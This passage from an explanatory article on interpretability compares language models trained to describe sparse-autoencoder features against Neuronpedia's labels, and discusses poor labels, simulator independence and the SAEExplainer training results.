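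Resemblance to the labels was a particularly poor guide to how the students would do on new kinds of input. Li and colleagues also asked for descriptions of whole activations, for which there were no labels. The trained Llama had a simulator score of 49.7 on these, compared with 43.3 for the untrained Llama and 38.9 for the copying baseline. Qwen3 scored only 21.1, although its descriptions of held-out features had resembled the labels almost as much as Llama's. Its low score may be because it needed an extra layer to convert Llama's activations, and that layer had been trained only on features.

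### When the label is wrong

The trained Llama's simulator score was 1.8 points higher than that of the labels it had learned from. The lead is small, but both sets of descriptions cover the same features, and in a paired test the labels were significantly worse than the best version of the student, which scored 45.6. The student could have surpassed the labels by averaging out some of the labeller's random mistakes, as described earlier.

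Li and colleagues looked for such mistakes in 100 of the student's descriptions that had scored zero for resemblance. They attributed about 43% of the zeros to poor labels, 27% to genuine mistakes by the student and 11% to the judge. The remaining 18% concerned features that fire so rarely that there is little evidence of what they respond to. The researchers count these as understandable errors by the student, which would raise the student's share to about 45%.

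One of the poor labels belonged to a feature that fires on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia described the feature as technical terms about computing, while the student described it as phrases that make comparisons or contrasts. The student was right, but its answer scored zero for resemblance to Neuronpedia's label.

These results show that scoring a student by its resemblance to the labels can seriously understate its ability, but not that it does so overall. The examination covered only disagreements, so it could find poor labels that the student had corrected but not those it had copied, which the judge gives full marks. Checking a random sample of descriptions against the passages would find both kinds.

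### How independent the simulator is

The simulator score may share this problem, even though it compares predictions with the feature's actual behaviour. Li and colleagues trained the simulator on labels from Neuronpedia, which was also the source of the student's labels, so it may have learned what Neuronpedia's descriptions tend to mean in practice, even where a person would read them differently.

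Suppose the labeller writes "legal terms" for features that fire on commas in contracts. A simulator trained on those labels could learn to predict firing on commas when given "legal terms". A student that copied the phrase would then get a high simulator score, even though the phrase would mislead a human reader. The score measures how useful a description is to this simulator, and only indirectly how useful it is to a person.

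The shared source weakens some comparisons more than others. It could easily put the untrained model at a disadvantage, because that model's wording is unfamiliar to the simulator. It cannot readily explain the trained student's lead over the copying baseline, because both use Neuronpedia's style. Its effect on the comparison with the labels themselves is less clear. The student may phrase its descriptions more typically than the original labeller did, and typical phrasing may be easier for a simulator to interpret. That could account for the student's 1.8-point lead even if its descriptions are no more accurate. Repeating the comparison with a simulator that had never seen Neuronpedia's labels, or with people making the predictions, would help settle this.

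The same work includes a task with labels that no model wrote, so the student had no labeller's style to copy. The researchers replaced some of a model's activations with those from a different sentence, for example one about Rome instead of Paris, and recorded as the label whether its answer changed and to what. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted the exact outcome for itself 64.0% of the time, up from 5.0%. The task still needs a partial-input baseline. A version trained without the inserted activation was right 59.9% of the time, so most of the score did not depend on the information the task was supposed to test.

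### Training on whether the feature fires

A feature's actual firing can help to train the student as well as test its descriptions. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first trained a student on Neuronpedia's labels, then had it write several descriptions of each new feature. Another language model wrote short texts to fit each description. The researchers ran these texts through the feature's model and recorded the feature's strongest response to any of them. They then trained the student to prefer descriptions whose texts made the feature fire strongly over plausible ones whose texts did not, and repeated the process once.

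Their main measure, generative accuracy, is how reliably a feature fires on texts written from its description. For features from one layer of Llama 3.1, the final student scored 58.4%, while the Neuronpedia labels it was first trained on scored 33.9%. In a test of the separate stages, the version that had only imitated labels did worst on all three main measures.

However, a stronger labeller would have closed most of the gap between the student and its original labels. Those labels were Neuronpedia's default descriptions, written by GPT-4o mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5's descriptions of the same features reached 55.7%. For a larger model, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, the student's advantage over the best available labels was greater, at 9.3 points in one of the two layers tested.

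The training also seems to have reduced one of the labeller's habits. In several examples from the two studies, Neuronpedia's description begins with a vague phrase about "technical terms", which looks like a default answer for anything to do with computers. He and colleagues measured how often features with little in common received similar descriptions, and found a rate of 15.9% for the original labels and 3.7% for the trained student.

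These results call for some caution because the main test closely resembles the reward used in training. In both, a language model writes texts from a description, and the researchers check whether the feature fires. A student could learn to write descriptions that work well in this procedure without getting better at describing the feature in ordinary text. It is reassuring that the student also beat the original labels on a different measure, how well a description captures the feature's effect on the model's output, by 4 to 15 points in all six combinations of model and layer.

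The reward depends only on the strongest response, so it may still favour descriptions that are too narrow. In one example, GPT-5 had described a feature as firing on present-tense verbs ending in "-s", but a text written from that description produced no response. The trained student wrote that the feature concerned film titles containing the word "Hates", and a text full of such titles produced a strength of 12.4, about four times the highest value that Neuronpedia had recorded. He and colleagues take this as proof that the student had gone beyond its labels. It shows that the student found a powerful trigger, but the feature might also fire on "hates" in ordinary sentences, or on other words. To find out, a developer would need to collect ordinary passages and measure what share of those that fit the description make the feature fire, and what share of those that make it fire fit the description.
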